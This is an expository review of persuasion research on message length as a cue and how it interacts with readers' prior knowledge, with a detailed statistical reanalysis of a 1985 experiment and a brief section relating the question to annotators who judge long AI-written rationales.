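# Message length as a persuasion heuristic, and how it depends on what the reader already knows

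## Arguments, cues and the two ways of judging a message

People judge a piece of writing partly on its reasons and partly on features that have little to do with them, such as the author's reputation or the number of pages. Social psychologists have studied the difference since the late 1970s, mostly in experiments where students read or hear the case for an unwelcome policy and then give their opinion of it. One claim from this work is that a longer message tends to persuade people who know little about its topic, even when the extra words add no real support, while people who know more respond to how good the arguments are.

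Suppose two students read an interview with a man who opposes environmental protection. One student has followed the subject for years, and the other knows almost nothing about it. One of the man's reasons is that industrialists dislike environmental controls because the controls reduce their profits, which gives anyone who isn't an industrialist little reason to object. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, built their weak messages from arguments like this one, averaging 71 words in the short version and 158 in the long. The long version added detail but made the same point. If the less informed student finds the long version more convincing than the short one, and the other student finds both equally poor, they are judging the same message in different ways. Wood and colleagues reported roughly this pattern.

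### Attitudes, arguments and cues

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, an object or an issue. Persuasion is any change in an attitude that results from exposure to a communication. A persuasive message is a communication in favour of a position, usually with reasons. Experimenters often pick a position that most of their subjects initially reject, since that leaves more room for opinions to change.

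On the same account, an argument is any information in the message that bears on the reader's own view of the position's merits. A cue is anything in the situation that can shift the reader's attitude without the reader working through the arguments. The same text can serve as either, depending on how the reader uses it. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with majestic mountain scenery and a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who is worried about tar may read the reasons as arguments. A teenager who doesn't smoke may think slightly better of the brand simply because there are twenty of them, in which case the length of the list acts as a cue.

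Argument quality is how well the reasons in a message support its conclusion. Persuasion experiments seldom measure this directly. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes Petty and Cacioppo's working definition, which is that a message is strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavourable. This definition is convenient because it guarantees that an attentive audience will respond differently to the two messages. But it also makes half of the theory, that people who think about the message prefer the strong version, close to true by definition, because "strong" means that people who thought about it in the pretest preferred it. Comparing these people with people who are thinking less hard is the informative part of the experiment.

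Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the usual strong and weak messages differ in both argument strength and argument valence, or roughly, in how believable a claimed outcome is and how desirable it is. A "strong" message may seem strong partly because it promises better outcomes. So when knowledgeable readers in an experiment respond to argument quality, they are responding to a difference that pretest readers also noticed, and have not necessarily reasoned well.

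### Two accounts of how people judge

Most persuasion research of the 1980s and 1990s grew out of two theories, as Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) noted when they argued that persuasion involves one process rather than two.

The terms "systematic" and "heuristic" come from Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*. In systematic processing, a reader tries to understand the arguments and assess whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, the reader skips most of that and applies a simple rule to something easy to notice, such as "experts are usually right" or "people generally agree with people they like". These rules come from experience. They save effort, but they lead readers to accept some conclusions they would have rejected after scrutiny and to reject some they would have accepted.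 Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, include "argument length equals argument strength" (the length rule, for short) among their examples. A person may apply such a rule deliberately or without noticing.

In the later version of this theory, the heuristic-systematic model, readers try to close the gap between their actual and desired confidence in a judgment with as little effort as possible. If a quick rule makes them confident enough, they stop there. If a gap remains, because the stakes are high or the rule is not very reassuring, they scrutinize the arguments, provided they are able to.

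Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model has a similar division under different names. "Elaboration" means careful thought about information relevant to the issue, and it runs along a continuum from none to thinking through every argument thoroughly. People near the high end change their minds by evaluating the arguments (the central route), while people near the low end do so through cues (the peripheral route). Petty and Cacioppo add that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

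The two sets of terms mostly correspond, but the peripheral route is broader than heuristic processing. It includes conditioning as well as rules, so someone may come to like a proposal because pleasant music was playing, without making any inference. Wood and colleagues chose the word "heuristic" because they meant an inference from a cue.

### Motivation and ability

In both theories, how closely readers examine the arguments depends on their motivation and ability to do so. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe says that motivation is affected by personal relevance and "need for cognition", a person's general taste for effortful thinking. He lists distraction and prior knowledge of the topic as factors that affect ability.

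Knowledge counts as ability because readers check a new claim by comparing it with relevant facts and experiences they can recall. A reader who can recall nothing relevant may understand every sentence and still be unable to tell whether any of it is true. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to an exam. A student who has studied relates each question to what he remembers of the material. One who hasn't studied relies on rules about exams in general, for example that "a" is seldom the right answer. He may be trying hard and drawing on real experience, but his experience is of taking tests rather than of the subject.

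So a motivated reader can still end up relying on cues. Petty and Cacioppo say that a person with high motivation and low ability wants to process the arguments but cannot, and may have to rely on shortcut inferences about whether the message is valid. In the terms of the other model, the reader has a confidence gap and cannot close it by scrutinizing the arguments, because trying harder does not supply the missing knowledge.

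Outside the laboratory, involvement and knowledge tend to occur together. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, point out that someone for whom an issue matters has probably thought about it before and has information to draw on. An experimenter can separate the two by telling a random half of the subjects that a policy will affect them, which raises their involvement without changing their knowledge. Long-standing knowledge, such as an environmentalist's, is much harder to assign at random. Studies of prior knowledge therefore usually measure what people already know, which leaves the effects of knowledge mixed with those of whatever accompanies it, including interest.

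### The trade-off between scrutiny and cues

The elaboration likelihood model postulates that cues such as message length become more important to persuasion, relative to arguments, as people become less motivated or able to process the arguments, and less important as scrutiny rises. O'Keefe stresses that this shift is only relative, so under the model argument quality can still influence inattentive readers and cues can still influence careful ones.

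The heuristic-systematic model does not require this trade-off. A person may do both kinds of processing at once, with several possible results. Chaiken and Ledgerwood illustrate them with an experiment that Chaiken and Maheswaran published in 1994, on a fictitious answering machine called the XT-100. Subjects read a product description that came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a Kmart promotional pamphlet, and whose arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Subjects who thought their opinion hardly mattered went by the source. Among those who thought it important, the outcome depended on how source and content fitted together:

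- Where the two conflicted, the arguments alone decided.
- Where they agreed, both had an effect, so the cue added something on top of the arguments.
- Where the arguments were ambiguous, the source coloured the thoughts people had about them, and it also affected attitudes directly.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the routes of the elaboration likelihood model as mutually exclusive. That seems too strong, because Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum and use the two routes as names for its ends. The elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model actually disagree about whether a cue must lose influence as scrutiny increases. If it must, as the first model implies, knowledge should weaken the effect of a longer message. The heuristic-systematic model allows that result too, but it also allows a knowledgeable reader to give a good argument extra credit for being long, or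 to read an unclear one more charitably because it looks thorough.

### How an experiment tells them apart

Experimenters cannot directly observe a reader applying a rule of thumb, so they vary the quality of the arguments and the cue independently, using every combination. They then test which of the two changes opinions, and for which readers.

Petty and colleagues played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recorded message arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong version gave statistics and other data, such as a reversal of falling test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, including a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post. Half the students believed the message was based on a report by a local high-school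 class, and half believed the report came from a national commission on higher education led by a Princeton professor. In each combination of argument strength and source, half the students heard that the change might come the following year, and half that it was ten years off.

When the exam was a year away, argument quality mattered more than the source. On a standardised scale where zero is average, strong arguments from the high-school class scored 0.61 and weak arguments from the commission scored −0.38. When the exam was ten years away, the order reversed. The commission's weak arguments scored 0.25 and the class's strong ones −0.12, though this difference was not statistically reliable. Averaged across the groups, strong arguments raised scores over weak ones by about 1.1 points among involved students and still by about 0.3 among the others, while an expert source raised them by about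 0.1 and 0.7 respectively.

The Missouri experiment deliberately used messages of the same length, each with eight arguments. Chaiken had earlier compared messages with six arguments and with two, treating the number of arguments as part of the content, and found that it swayed only the more involved readers. Petty and colleagues objected that readers can notice roughly how many arguments a message has without thinking about any of them, so the involved readers might also have been using a cue, though a different one. To find out whether length works as a cue, an experiment has to vary length and quality separately.

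It also has to compare readers who differ in knowledge. The invented figures below show how many points readers' opinions moved toward the message's position. The effect of quality is the average for strong messages minus the average for weak ones, and the effect of length is the average for long messages minus the average for short ones.

| Reader | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short | Effect of quality | Effect of length |
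|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High knowledge | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Length adds 2 points among readers with little knowledge and nothing among readers with a lot, while quality adds 1 point and 3 points respectively. The 3-point effect of quality shows that the message could move knowledgeable readers. If the experimenter had varied only length, the zero effect on these readers might have meant that they were too stubborn or bored to be moved by anything in the message.

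To show that message length affects novices and knowledgeable readers differently, a study must test the difference between the two effects (here, 2 minus 0). Finding a statistically significant effect among novices and a nonsignificant one among knowledgeable readers is not enough, because the first may fall just inside the conventional threshold and the second just outside it. In the Missouri experiment, both relevant interactions were statistically significant, though the one between involvement and expertise only narrowly.

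Researchers can also tell little from opinions alone about what a reader was thinking, so they often ask subjects to list their thoughts or recall the arguments. Recall is a poor guide. Petty and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many arguments students remembered and how much they agreed, so remembering an argument is evidently not the same as having weighed it.

### Readers of AI-written reasoning

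The same question now comes up for text that AI models write. Many models produce a reasoning trace (or "chain of thought"), the step-by-step text generated before an answer. A model may also give an explanation, which is text meant to justify the answer to the reader and is often generated afterwards. This report calls either of these a rationale when it is shown to someone who has to judge the answer. Often that person is an annotator, who is paid to rate or compare model outputs and whose judgments developers may use to train or evaluate models. Rationales can run to many pages, and the annotator may know little about the subject. Being paid can motivate annotators to read carefully without giving them the knowledge to check a proof or a diagnosis. A large difference from the persuasion experiments is that a model's answer is often right or wrong, whereas whether seniors should sit an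 exam is a matter of opinion. Researchers can therefore ask whether a long rationale misleads people as well as whether it persuades them.

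## The 1985 experiment on message length and prior knowledge

The claim that length especially sways less informed readers goes back to an experiment with 120 psychology students at the University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee. Wood and colleagues expected knowledgeable readers to respond to argument quality and hardly at all to length, and less knowledgeable readers to do the reverse. Readers with moderate knowledge might respond to both.

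### Students, retrieval scores and messages

The students came to two sessions, one to two weeks apart. In the first, they answered questionnaires about seven social issues, including environmental preservation. They rated their opinion of preservation on a 15-point scale. They also had two minutes to list facts they believed about it and another two minutes to list things they had done about it. *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory* (Wood, 1982) had introduced this task. Two raters counted the separate items, and the retrieval score was the number of beliefs plus actions.

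Wood and colleagues then divided the students into three groups of nearly equal size:

- low retrieval: three items or fewer (39 students)
- medium retrieval: four to six items (41 students)
- high retrieval: seven items or more (40 students)

The knowledge groups divide a single pool of psychology students. Someone who listed four facts about preservation and three things they had done for it counted as high-knowledge, which doesn't imply expertise in ecology.

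In the second session each student read a transcript of an interview, supposedly from an opinion survey on campus. The cover story was that reading someone else's opinion puts people in the right frame of mind to examine their own. The man interviewed, a biology graduate student, said he was not very strongly in favour of preservation and gave three reasons. Each student received one of four versions of those reasons (strong or weak, long or short) at random.

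The strong message made these points:

- Environmental regulation slows economic growth, raises unemployment and uses up money that would normally go to worker safety and retirement benefits.
- The world's population keeps growing, so the United States will need preserved land for farming if it is to supply grain to less developed countries.
- The country has to use more of its own coal and shale oil to depend less on foreign oil.

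The weak message contained the argument about industrialists' profits and two others. One was that a third world war will destroy most life on the planet, so future generations won't be around to appreciate the environment. The other was that the country needs coal to solve the energy crisis, even though burning it would put more sulphur dioxide and particulates into the air.

The strong message also cited credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak one relied on people like a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company in Detroit. A reader can spot that difference without knowing anything about the environment, which makes the results below harder to interpret.

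Wood and colleagues wrote a long and a short version of each argument. The strong arguments averaged 160 words in the long version and 83 in the short one, and the weak arguments were about as long. Each message had three arguments, so the long messages contained roughly 480 words of reasons and the short ones 210 to 250. The extra words added detail but essentially no new points, and pretest readers rated the long and short versions about equally strong and equally easy to understand.

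After reading, the students gave their opinions on a range of issues, including preservation. The experimenter then asked for their thoughts about the interview and their ratings of the message and the man.

### The opinion scores

On the opinion scale, 1 meant "very favorable" to preservation and 15 meant "very unfavorable", so a higher score means the student moved further toward the message's position. Wood and colleagues adjusted the scores for the opinion each student had given in the first session. The last two columns below are differences between simple averages of the cells, as in the invented example earlier.

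| Retrieval | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short | Effect of quality | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The results in the low and high rows are close to the prediction. Doubling the length moved low-retrieval readers by 1.5 points but barely moved high-retrieval readers. Better arguments moved high-retrieval readers by 1.1 points.

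Opinions did not change very much, though. The average rose from 2.18 before the message to 4.21 afterwards. The midpoint of the scale is 8, so even the most persuaded group, at 5.86, still favored preservation. The length effect in this experiment is a difference in how much the students' enthusiasm for preservation fell.

The most persuaded group was the low-retrieval readers who got the long, weak message. Under the theory, argument quality should matter little to these readers, but there is no reason for them to be more persuaded by weak arguments than by strong ones. The difference of 0.8 points was not statistically significant (F = 1.85), so it may well be due to chance.

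Readers who could recall more were also persuaded less overall. Averaged over the four messages, the scores were about 4.6, 4.0 and 3.4 for the low, medium and high retrieval groups, a significant downward trend (F = 9.37, p < .01). This resistance does not fully explain why length failed to affect the high-retrieval group. The strong message moved these readers by nearly two points, yet their scores for the long and short versions were almost the same (4.01 and 3.95). Resistance could explain the result for the weak message, where their scores of 2.93 and 2.76 were close to where students started.

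### Whether knowledge changed the effect of length

For low-retrieval readers, the effect of length was significant (F = 6.73, p < .05). When a test compares only two averages, the square root of F is the difference between them in standard errors, here about 2.6. One standard error is therefore about 0.57 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.6 points. Length probably mattered to these readers, but the estimate of how much is very imprecise.

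For the medium and high groups, F was below 1. It would be a mistake to infer from this contrast alone that knowledge changed the effect of length. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe this mistake as very common and illustrate it with two groups of 20 people in which two variables have virtually the same relationship, but the correlation is significant in only one group.

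A blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives a more extreme example. Most researchers would treat a p-value of 0.005 as strong evidence and ignore one of 0.2. These p-values correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the estimates are only 1.5 standard errors apart. Because both estimates are uncertain, the difference between them has a standard error about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as large as either one's. The two results therefore differ by only about 1.1 of these larger standard errors, which is unremarkable.

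In the 1985 data, the effect of length was 1.5 points for low-retrieval readers and 0.1 for high-retrieval readers, a gap of 1.4 points. By the same arithmetic, the standard error of the gap is about 0.57 × √2, or 0.8, which puts the gap about 1.7 standard errors from zero. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 3.0 points, so the data are compatible with knowledge making either no difference or a very big difference to the effect of length.

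Wood and colleagues tested for any difference in the effect of length among the three retrieval groups and found no significant interaction (F = 1.84, p < .17). A narrower test, for an effect of length that falls steadily from low to high retrieval, came closer to significance (F = 2.85, p < .10).

In their defence, Wood and colleagues had predicted the direction of the trend, and a one-sided test would have put the p-value just under the conventional threshold of .05. The medium group also resembled the high group, and comparing low-retrieval readers with everyone else gives a gap of about 1.9 standard errors. But one would think to make that comparison only after seeing the averages, and Wood and colleagues had thought that medium-retrieval readers might respond to length as well.

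The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. It divided students into twelve cells (three levels of retrieval by four messages), with 8 to 14 students in each. If the true gap were the 1.4 points observed, an experiment of this size would find a significant trend only about 40% of the time. So the nonsignificant interaction is not much evidence against the hypothesis either.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables and found that the correlations that were significant by chance ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 people, and from about 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. Among the 39 low-retrieval readers, the effect of length had to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant, so any significant result from this group was bound to look large. The real effect is probably smaller than 1.5 points.

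The evidence that knowledge changes how readers respond to argument quality is somewhat better. The interaction between retrieval and argument quality was marginal overall (F = 2.78, p < .07), but its steady trend from low to high retrieval was significant (F = 5.63, p < .05). However, the effect of quality differed by 1.9 points between the low and high groups, and 0.8 of those points came from the low-retrieval readers' puzzling preference for the weak message. Among high-retrieval readers alone, the effect of quality only just reached significance (F = 3.94).

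Wood and colleagues are less careful in their discussion than in their results. They write that low-retrieval readers "were unaffected by variations in message quality", but the data allow anything from a preference for weak arguments of almost 2 points to a preference for strong ones of about 0.4. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, a survey of published articles, counts this kind of wording as a misinterpretation because it treats an effect the researchers didn't find as absent. The same criticism applies to the more famous half of the finding, that length did not affect knowledgeable readers. A confidence interval for the effect of length on those readers runs from about −1.0 to 1.2 points.

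### What the less informed readers noticed

The less informed, low-retrieval students distinguished good arguments from bad ones nearly as sharply as the high-retrieval students did, even though a longer message could be said to have persuaded them regardless of content. Students rated the message on four 15-point scales for how strong its arguments were, how carefully the man had thought it out, how convincing it was and how fairly it evaluated the evidence. Wood and colleagues averaged these ratings into an index of validity. Low-retrieval students gave the strong message about 10.5 and the weak one about 6.4, while high-retrieval students gave them 10.3 and 5.8.

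Their written thoughts apparently showed the same pattern. Across all students, the strong message drew an average of 1.05 favourable thoughts and 2.57 counterarguments, while the weak message drew 0.10 and 3.92. Wood and colleagues say this also held for low-retrieval readers, but don't report their figures separately.

So these readers recognised the weak message as weak and mentally argued against it, but still moved toward its position at least as far as readers of the strong message did. Wood and colleagues explain that they had made the strong message strong with statistics and respectable sources, which a reader can notice without assessing whether the arguments hold up. They suggest that low-retrieval readers were less confident in a judgment made on that basis than in one based on length, so it didn't affect their opinions. They add that in the Missouri experiment by Petty and colleagues,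 students who seemed to be using simple rules also rated strong arguments as better without being more persuaded by them.

This is possible, but nobody asked the students how confident they were in either judgment. It is also unclear why "this comes from the *Wall Street Journal*" should reassure readers less than "this is long". The order of the questions suggests another explanation. Students gave their opinion of preservation first and rated the message afterwards. Low-retrieval readers may have formed an opinion without thinking much about the arguments, then evaluated them properly when they had to rate them. If so, they were able to judge these arguments but hadn't done so when they gave their opinion, which is a different explanation from a lack of knowledge.

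Low-retrieval readers rated long messages only slightly more valid than short ones, with averages of 8.7 and 8.2, and length had no significant effect on validity ratings in the sample as a whole. This is a more serious difficulty for the length rule, because readers who reason that a long message probably has better support should rate it as better supported. Wood and colleagues had allowed for this result in advance by proposing that a cue can lead readers to accept a conclusion directly, without changing how they evaluate the arguments. Their proposal keeps the theory consistent with the data, but no measurement in the experiment shows readers inferring strength from length, so that inference is a guess about why the opinions came out as they did.

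Length did affect how students saw the man himself. They rated him as more expert when his message was long (F = 3.79, p = .05), by about 0.9 points on average. Since Wood and colleagues found no significant interaction with retrieval, this result nominally covers everyone. The averages for the separate groups look quite different from one another:

| Retrieval | Expertise, long message | Expertise, short message | Difference |
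|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| High | 10.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |

Low-retrieval readers, whose opinions responded to length, gave the man no extra credit for a longer message, while high-retrieval readers, whose opinions did not, gave him a lot. The contrast was sharpest for the weak message, where high-retrieval readers rated him 9.1 when it was long and 6.3 when it was short. The published F values imply that the gap between the high and low groups is about two standard errors, which makes it slightly better supported than the gap in opinions for which the experiment is known. This pattern was also picked out after the fact from a table of sixty averages, so it deserves the same suspicion. Still, it hardly suggests that knowledgeable readers were unaffected by length.

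Wood and colleagues take the sensitivity of medium- and high-retrieval readers to length as a sign that people can process a message heuristically and systematically at the same time, as the heuristic-systematic model allows. On their account, these readers noticed the length, but they also examined the arguments carefully and found information that contradicted the length rule, so length did not affect their opinions.

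This explanation fits the weak message, where close reading would show that the extra words added nothing, but not the strong one. Close reading of the strong message would have confirmed what its length suggested, and in that case the heuristic-systematic model predicts that the cue will add to the effect of the arguments, as it did when *Consumer Reports* endorsed a good answering machine. Yet the long strong message persuaded high-retrieval readers no more than the short strong one. The elaboration likelihood model explains this result more easily, since it predicts that cues lose influence as scrutiny rises. With about ten students per cell, though, the comparison can't decide between the models.

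### What the students wrote down

Wood and colleagues also looked for signs of how the students had been thinking. Two coders sorted the listed thoughts into those about the content of the message ("I didn't believe his claims about unemployment"), those about the message as a whole ("His ideas were OK") and those about the man ("The guy was a jerk"). If knowledgeable readers process systematically, they should have more thoughts about content than less knowledgeable readers, who should have more thoughts about the message as a whole.

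The results lean that way. Averaged over the four messages, low-retrieval readers listed about 0.9 thoughts on content and 1.6 on the message as a whole, while high-retrieval readers listed about 1.6 and 1.4. The interaction between retrieval and type of thought fell just short of significance (F = 2.35, p < .06), but the rise in content thoughts from low to high retrieval was significant (F = 3.98, p < .05). Low-retrieval readers listed significantly more thoughts about the message as a whole than medium-retrieval readers, but not significantly more than high-retrieval readers.

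It is harder to say what this means for length. Wood and colleagues describe the less informed readers as focusing on "structural features of the message". But that category included any remark about the message as a whole, even "His statistics were questionable", which sounds more like scrutiny than a rule of thumb. Among the published examples, the closest to a comment on length is "He talked a lot", which the coders classed as neutral. There is no count of thoughts that mentioned length, which would have been more useful. The difference in content thoughts could also have a simpler cause. The retrieval score counts how many things a student writes down about preservation in a few minutes, so it is not very surprising that students with high scores later wrote down more about a message on preservation.

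Memory and comprehension don't seem to account for the results. High-retrieval readers could summarise an average of 2.73 of the three arguments, medium-retrieval readers 2.59 and low-retrieval readers 2.49, and the trend was not significant. The less informed students had read and remembered most of the arguments, even though they did not act on the arguments' quality.

To connect thoughts with persuasion, Wood and colleagues calculated correlations within each group. The idea is that if high-retrieval readers change their minds because of the arguments, then those with more positive thoughts about the content should change more. For low-retrieval readers, positive thoughts about the message as a whole should play that part. The correlations were in the expected direction but small:

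| Readers | Thoughts | Correlation with opinion change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High retrieval | Positive, about content | .28 | < .10 |
| Low retrieval | Positive, about the message as a whole | .27 | < .15 |
| Low retrieval | Negative, about the message as a whole | −.19 | < .25 |
| Medium retrieval | Positive, about the man | .22 | < .20 |

None of these correlations is significant by the usual standard, and a correlation of .28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in opinion change. Wood and colleagues did not expect the result for medium-retrieval readers. In a footnote, they report finding no significant differences between the correlations for high- and low-retrieval readers. The correlations therefore add very little to the account of high-retrieval readers, although Wood and colleagues write in their discussion that the correlations "substantiated" it. Even a strong correlation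 would not have shown whether the thoughts changed the students' opinions or the students came up with thoughts to suit opinions they already had.

### Knowledge or something that comes with it

Wood and colleagues measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so high- and low-retrieval students may have differed in other ways too. The researchers consider two possibilities.

The first is a general trait, such as diligence or verbal fluency, that might lead some students both to write long lists about everything and to read more critically. To check, Wood and colleagues tried to predict opinion change on preservation from how much students had listed about an unrelated topic, psychological research. They found no significant effect and concluded that the score reflects something specific to the topic. They say this agrees with Wood's earlier study.

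The 1985 experiment's nonsignificant result with 120 students does not rule out that the score partly reflects some general habit of mind. Wood had also tested whether lists about unrelated topics predicted opinion change in a 1982 persuasion experiment, with 65 students and a similar message against preservation. Lists about abortion did not predict how much students changed their opinions, but students who listed few actions related to psychological research changed their opinions about preservation more than those who listed many (p < .05). This effect was weaker than the one for lists about preservation, so most of what the score measures may still be specific to the topic.

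Involvement is the bigger concern because self-rated involvement in preservation correlated with retrieval scores at .51 among 48 people in a pretest. With a correlation that high, many of the readers in the high-retrieval group must also have been the ones who cared most. Involvement alone can produce half of the 1985 pattern, since raising students' involvement in the Missouri experiment made them more responsive to argument quality. High-retrieval readers might have responded to argument quality simply because preservation mattered to them and they read carefully.

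Wood and colleagues reply that involvement affects persuasion indirectly, by changing how people process a message. For instance, it may make relevant information easier to recall, and they had measured that recall directly. If they are right, it makes little difference whether the knowledge came from caring about the topic or from somewhere else. But their reply holds only if involvement works mainly through recall, and involvement could also make people try harder with whatever they can recall.

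The retrieval score makes knowledge and involvement harder to separate, because half of it is a list of things the student has done for the environment. When Wood and colleagues analysed these actions separately from the beliefs that make up the other half, actions predicted opinion change better. Someone who has spent weekends picking up litter has probably learned something about pollution, but has also shown that they care about it. In Wood's 1982 study, students who listed many actions rated themselves as both better informed and more involved than students who listed few. Dividing those students by involvement instead of retrieval gave a similar result, with the more involved students changing their opinions less.

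Wood also argued that involvement could not explain the results of both experiments. In the second, students agreed to argue in favour of preservation, some of them for $5. Earlier research suggested that involved people are especially ready to accept messages on their own side, but students who could recall many past actions kept their opinions fairly steady, whether or not they had been paid. However, a footnote reports that self-rated involvement produced much the same pattern as retrieval in this experiment too. This counts against one older theory of what involvement does, but it still does not separate the effects of involvement from those of retrieval.

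Wood and colleagues do not report an analysis of the 1985 data that held involvement constant. Such an analysis might have helped, but with a correlation of .51 and about 40 students in each group, it would probably have been inconclusive.

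## What counts as length: words, arguments or information

Wood and colleagues varied the number of words and kept the number of arguments at three. Yet the evidence they cited for the length rule was an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which some students agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Nine arguments take up more space than three, but they may also make a better case, and a reader who responds to a better case isn't using a rule of thumb.

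### One message lengthened in three ways

The table below gives a one-sentence case for opening a library on Sundays, followed by three 29-word versions that add words, arguments and information respectively.

| What changes | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | The library should open on Sundays, because people who work all week can't get there. | 15 |
| More words | It is my view that the library should open on Sundays, and the reason for this is that people who work all week are not able to get there. | 29 |
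| More arguments | The library should open on Sundays, because people who work all week can't get there, students need somewhere quiet to study, and the building is heated for concerts anyway. | 29 |
| More information | The library should open on Sundays, because people who work all week can't get there. In a survey, 130 of 400 local residents gave this reason for never visiting. | 29 |

The wordy version gives the same single reason as the original. If readers find it more convincing, the cause must be its length or something that came with the length, such as a more formal tone. The other two versions give readers something new to think about. Someone who doubted that working people stayed away now has a survey result to consider, and might change their mind because they read carefully.

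Information density is the amount of relevant information per word. If we count only reasons, the wordy version is about half as dense as the original, and the version with three arguments is about one and a half times as dense as the original. An experimenter who recorded only word counts would treat these two versions as equally long. Outside the laboratory, longer messages often contain more reasons and more facts, so we can't tell from a preference for them whether readers are responding to the words, the reasons or the facts.

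The distinction between arguments and information is less clear than it looks in the table. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* defines arguments broadly enough that the survey result would count as one too. But experimenters who count arguments usually mean separate reasons, each of which may contain several such pieces of information.

The 1985 experiment came close to varying only the number of words, but its long versions also added detail, which is a kind of information. This might explain why high-retrieval students thought the man was more expert when his message was long. They may have taken the detail, rather than the length itself, as a sign that he knew his subject.

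### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, published in 1984, again concerned a comprehensive exam for students. Undergraduates read an editorial that gave three or nine arguments for the exam, either strong or weak. Some believed the exam would be introduced the next year, which made it personally relevant to them, while others believed it would be introduced in ten years.

One strong argument in Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), *“Top 10” reasons*, was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exam. One weak argument was that making graduate students but not undergraduates take such exams is like racial discrimination.

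Uninvolved students agreed more when there were nine arguments than when there were three. As Weaver and colleagues describe the results, nine weak arguments persuaded these students more than three strong ones, while involved students found the three strong ones more persuasive. Involved students agreed more when strong arguments were added and less when weak ones were added.

The weak arguments make it possible to distinguish readers who merely count arguments from readers who weigh them. Nine strong arguments should persuade both kinds of reader equally well, but nine weak ones should impress those who count and put off those who weigh.

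It is less clear what the uninvolved students were responding to. They may have noticed the number of arguments or the amount of text, or they may have half-read the editorial and got the impression that there was a lot to be said for the exam. Only a response to the amount of text would be the length rule in the strict sense. The experiment also varied how much students cared about the exam, not how much they knew about it. Wood and colleagues therefore had to assume that more words would work like more arguments and that a lack of knowledge would work like a lack of involvement.

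### Six arguments or two

In Chaiken's (1980) first experiment, the number of arguments seemed to matter to the opposite group of readers. Chaiken recruited 207 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts and analysed data from 183 of them. They read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. He gave either six arguments or two picked at random from those six. Just beforehand, he either praised undergraduates or insulted them. Involved students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, while the others expected to discuss a different one.

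Students gave their opinions immediately and again about ten days later, when an interviewer phoned them, supposedly for a campus survey. The table shows how far their opinions had moved toward the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, averaged across the likable and unlikable versions of him.

| Students and time | Six arguments | Two arguments | Effect of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved, immediately | 3.04 | 1.34 | 1.70 |
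| Uninvolved, immediately | 2.29 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| Involved, ten days later | 2.59 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| Uninvolved, ten days later | 2.04 | 0.59 | 1.45 |

Chaiken concluded that the number of arguments affected involved students (F = 4.62, p < .05) but not uninvolved ones (F = 1.48). But the interaction between number and involvement was not significant (p = .24), and Chaiken acknowledged that the evidence for a difference was weak. By the time of the phone call, the effect was larger among uninvolved students. It seems more reasonable to conclude that extra arguments helped in general. Averaged over all students, six arguments initially moved opinions by 2.67 points and two moved them by 1.47, a significant difference (F = 6.14, p < .05).

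Other measures suggest that the number of arguments affected students in more than one way. Students who read six arguments recalled 2.81 of them on average, while those who read two recalled 1.56. The students who read six also reported putting more effort into reading and rated the topic as more important. The elaboration likelihood model allows the same feature of a message to supply arguments, act as a cue or change how hard people think. A longer message might therefore persuade people by convincing them that the issue deserves attention.

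Chaiken ran a second experiment with 80 students at the University of Toronto, but it is weak evidence about length because a likable speaker always gave one argument and an unlikable speaker always gave five. Students who thought a switch to trimesters might come soon moved 3.73 points after the unlikable speaker's five arguments and 2.78 after the likable speaker's one, a nonsignificant difference. Students who thought the switch was years away moved 2.18 points for the unlikable speaker and 4.68 for the likable one. If these uninvolved students used the number of arguments as a cue at all, the speaker's likability outweighed it.

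### Whether the results conflict

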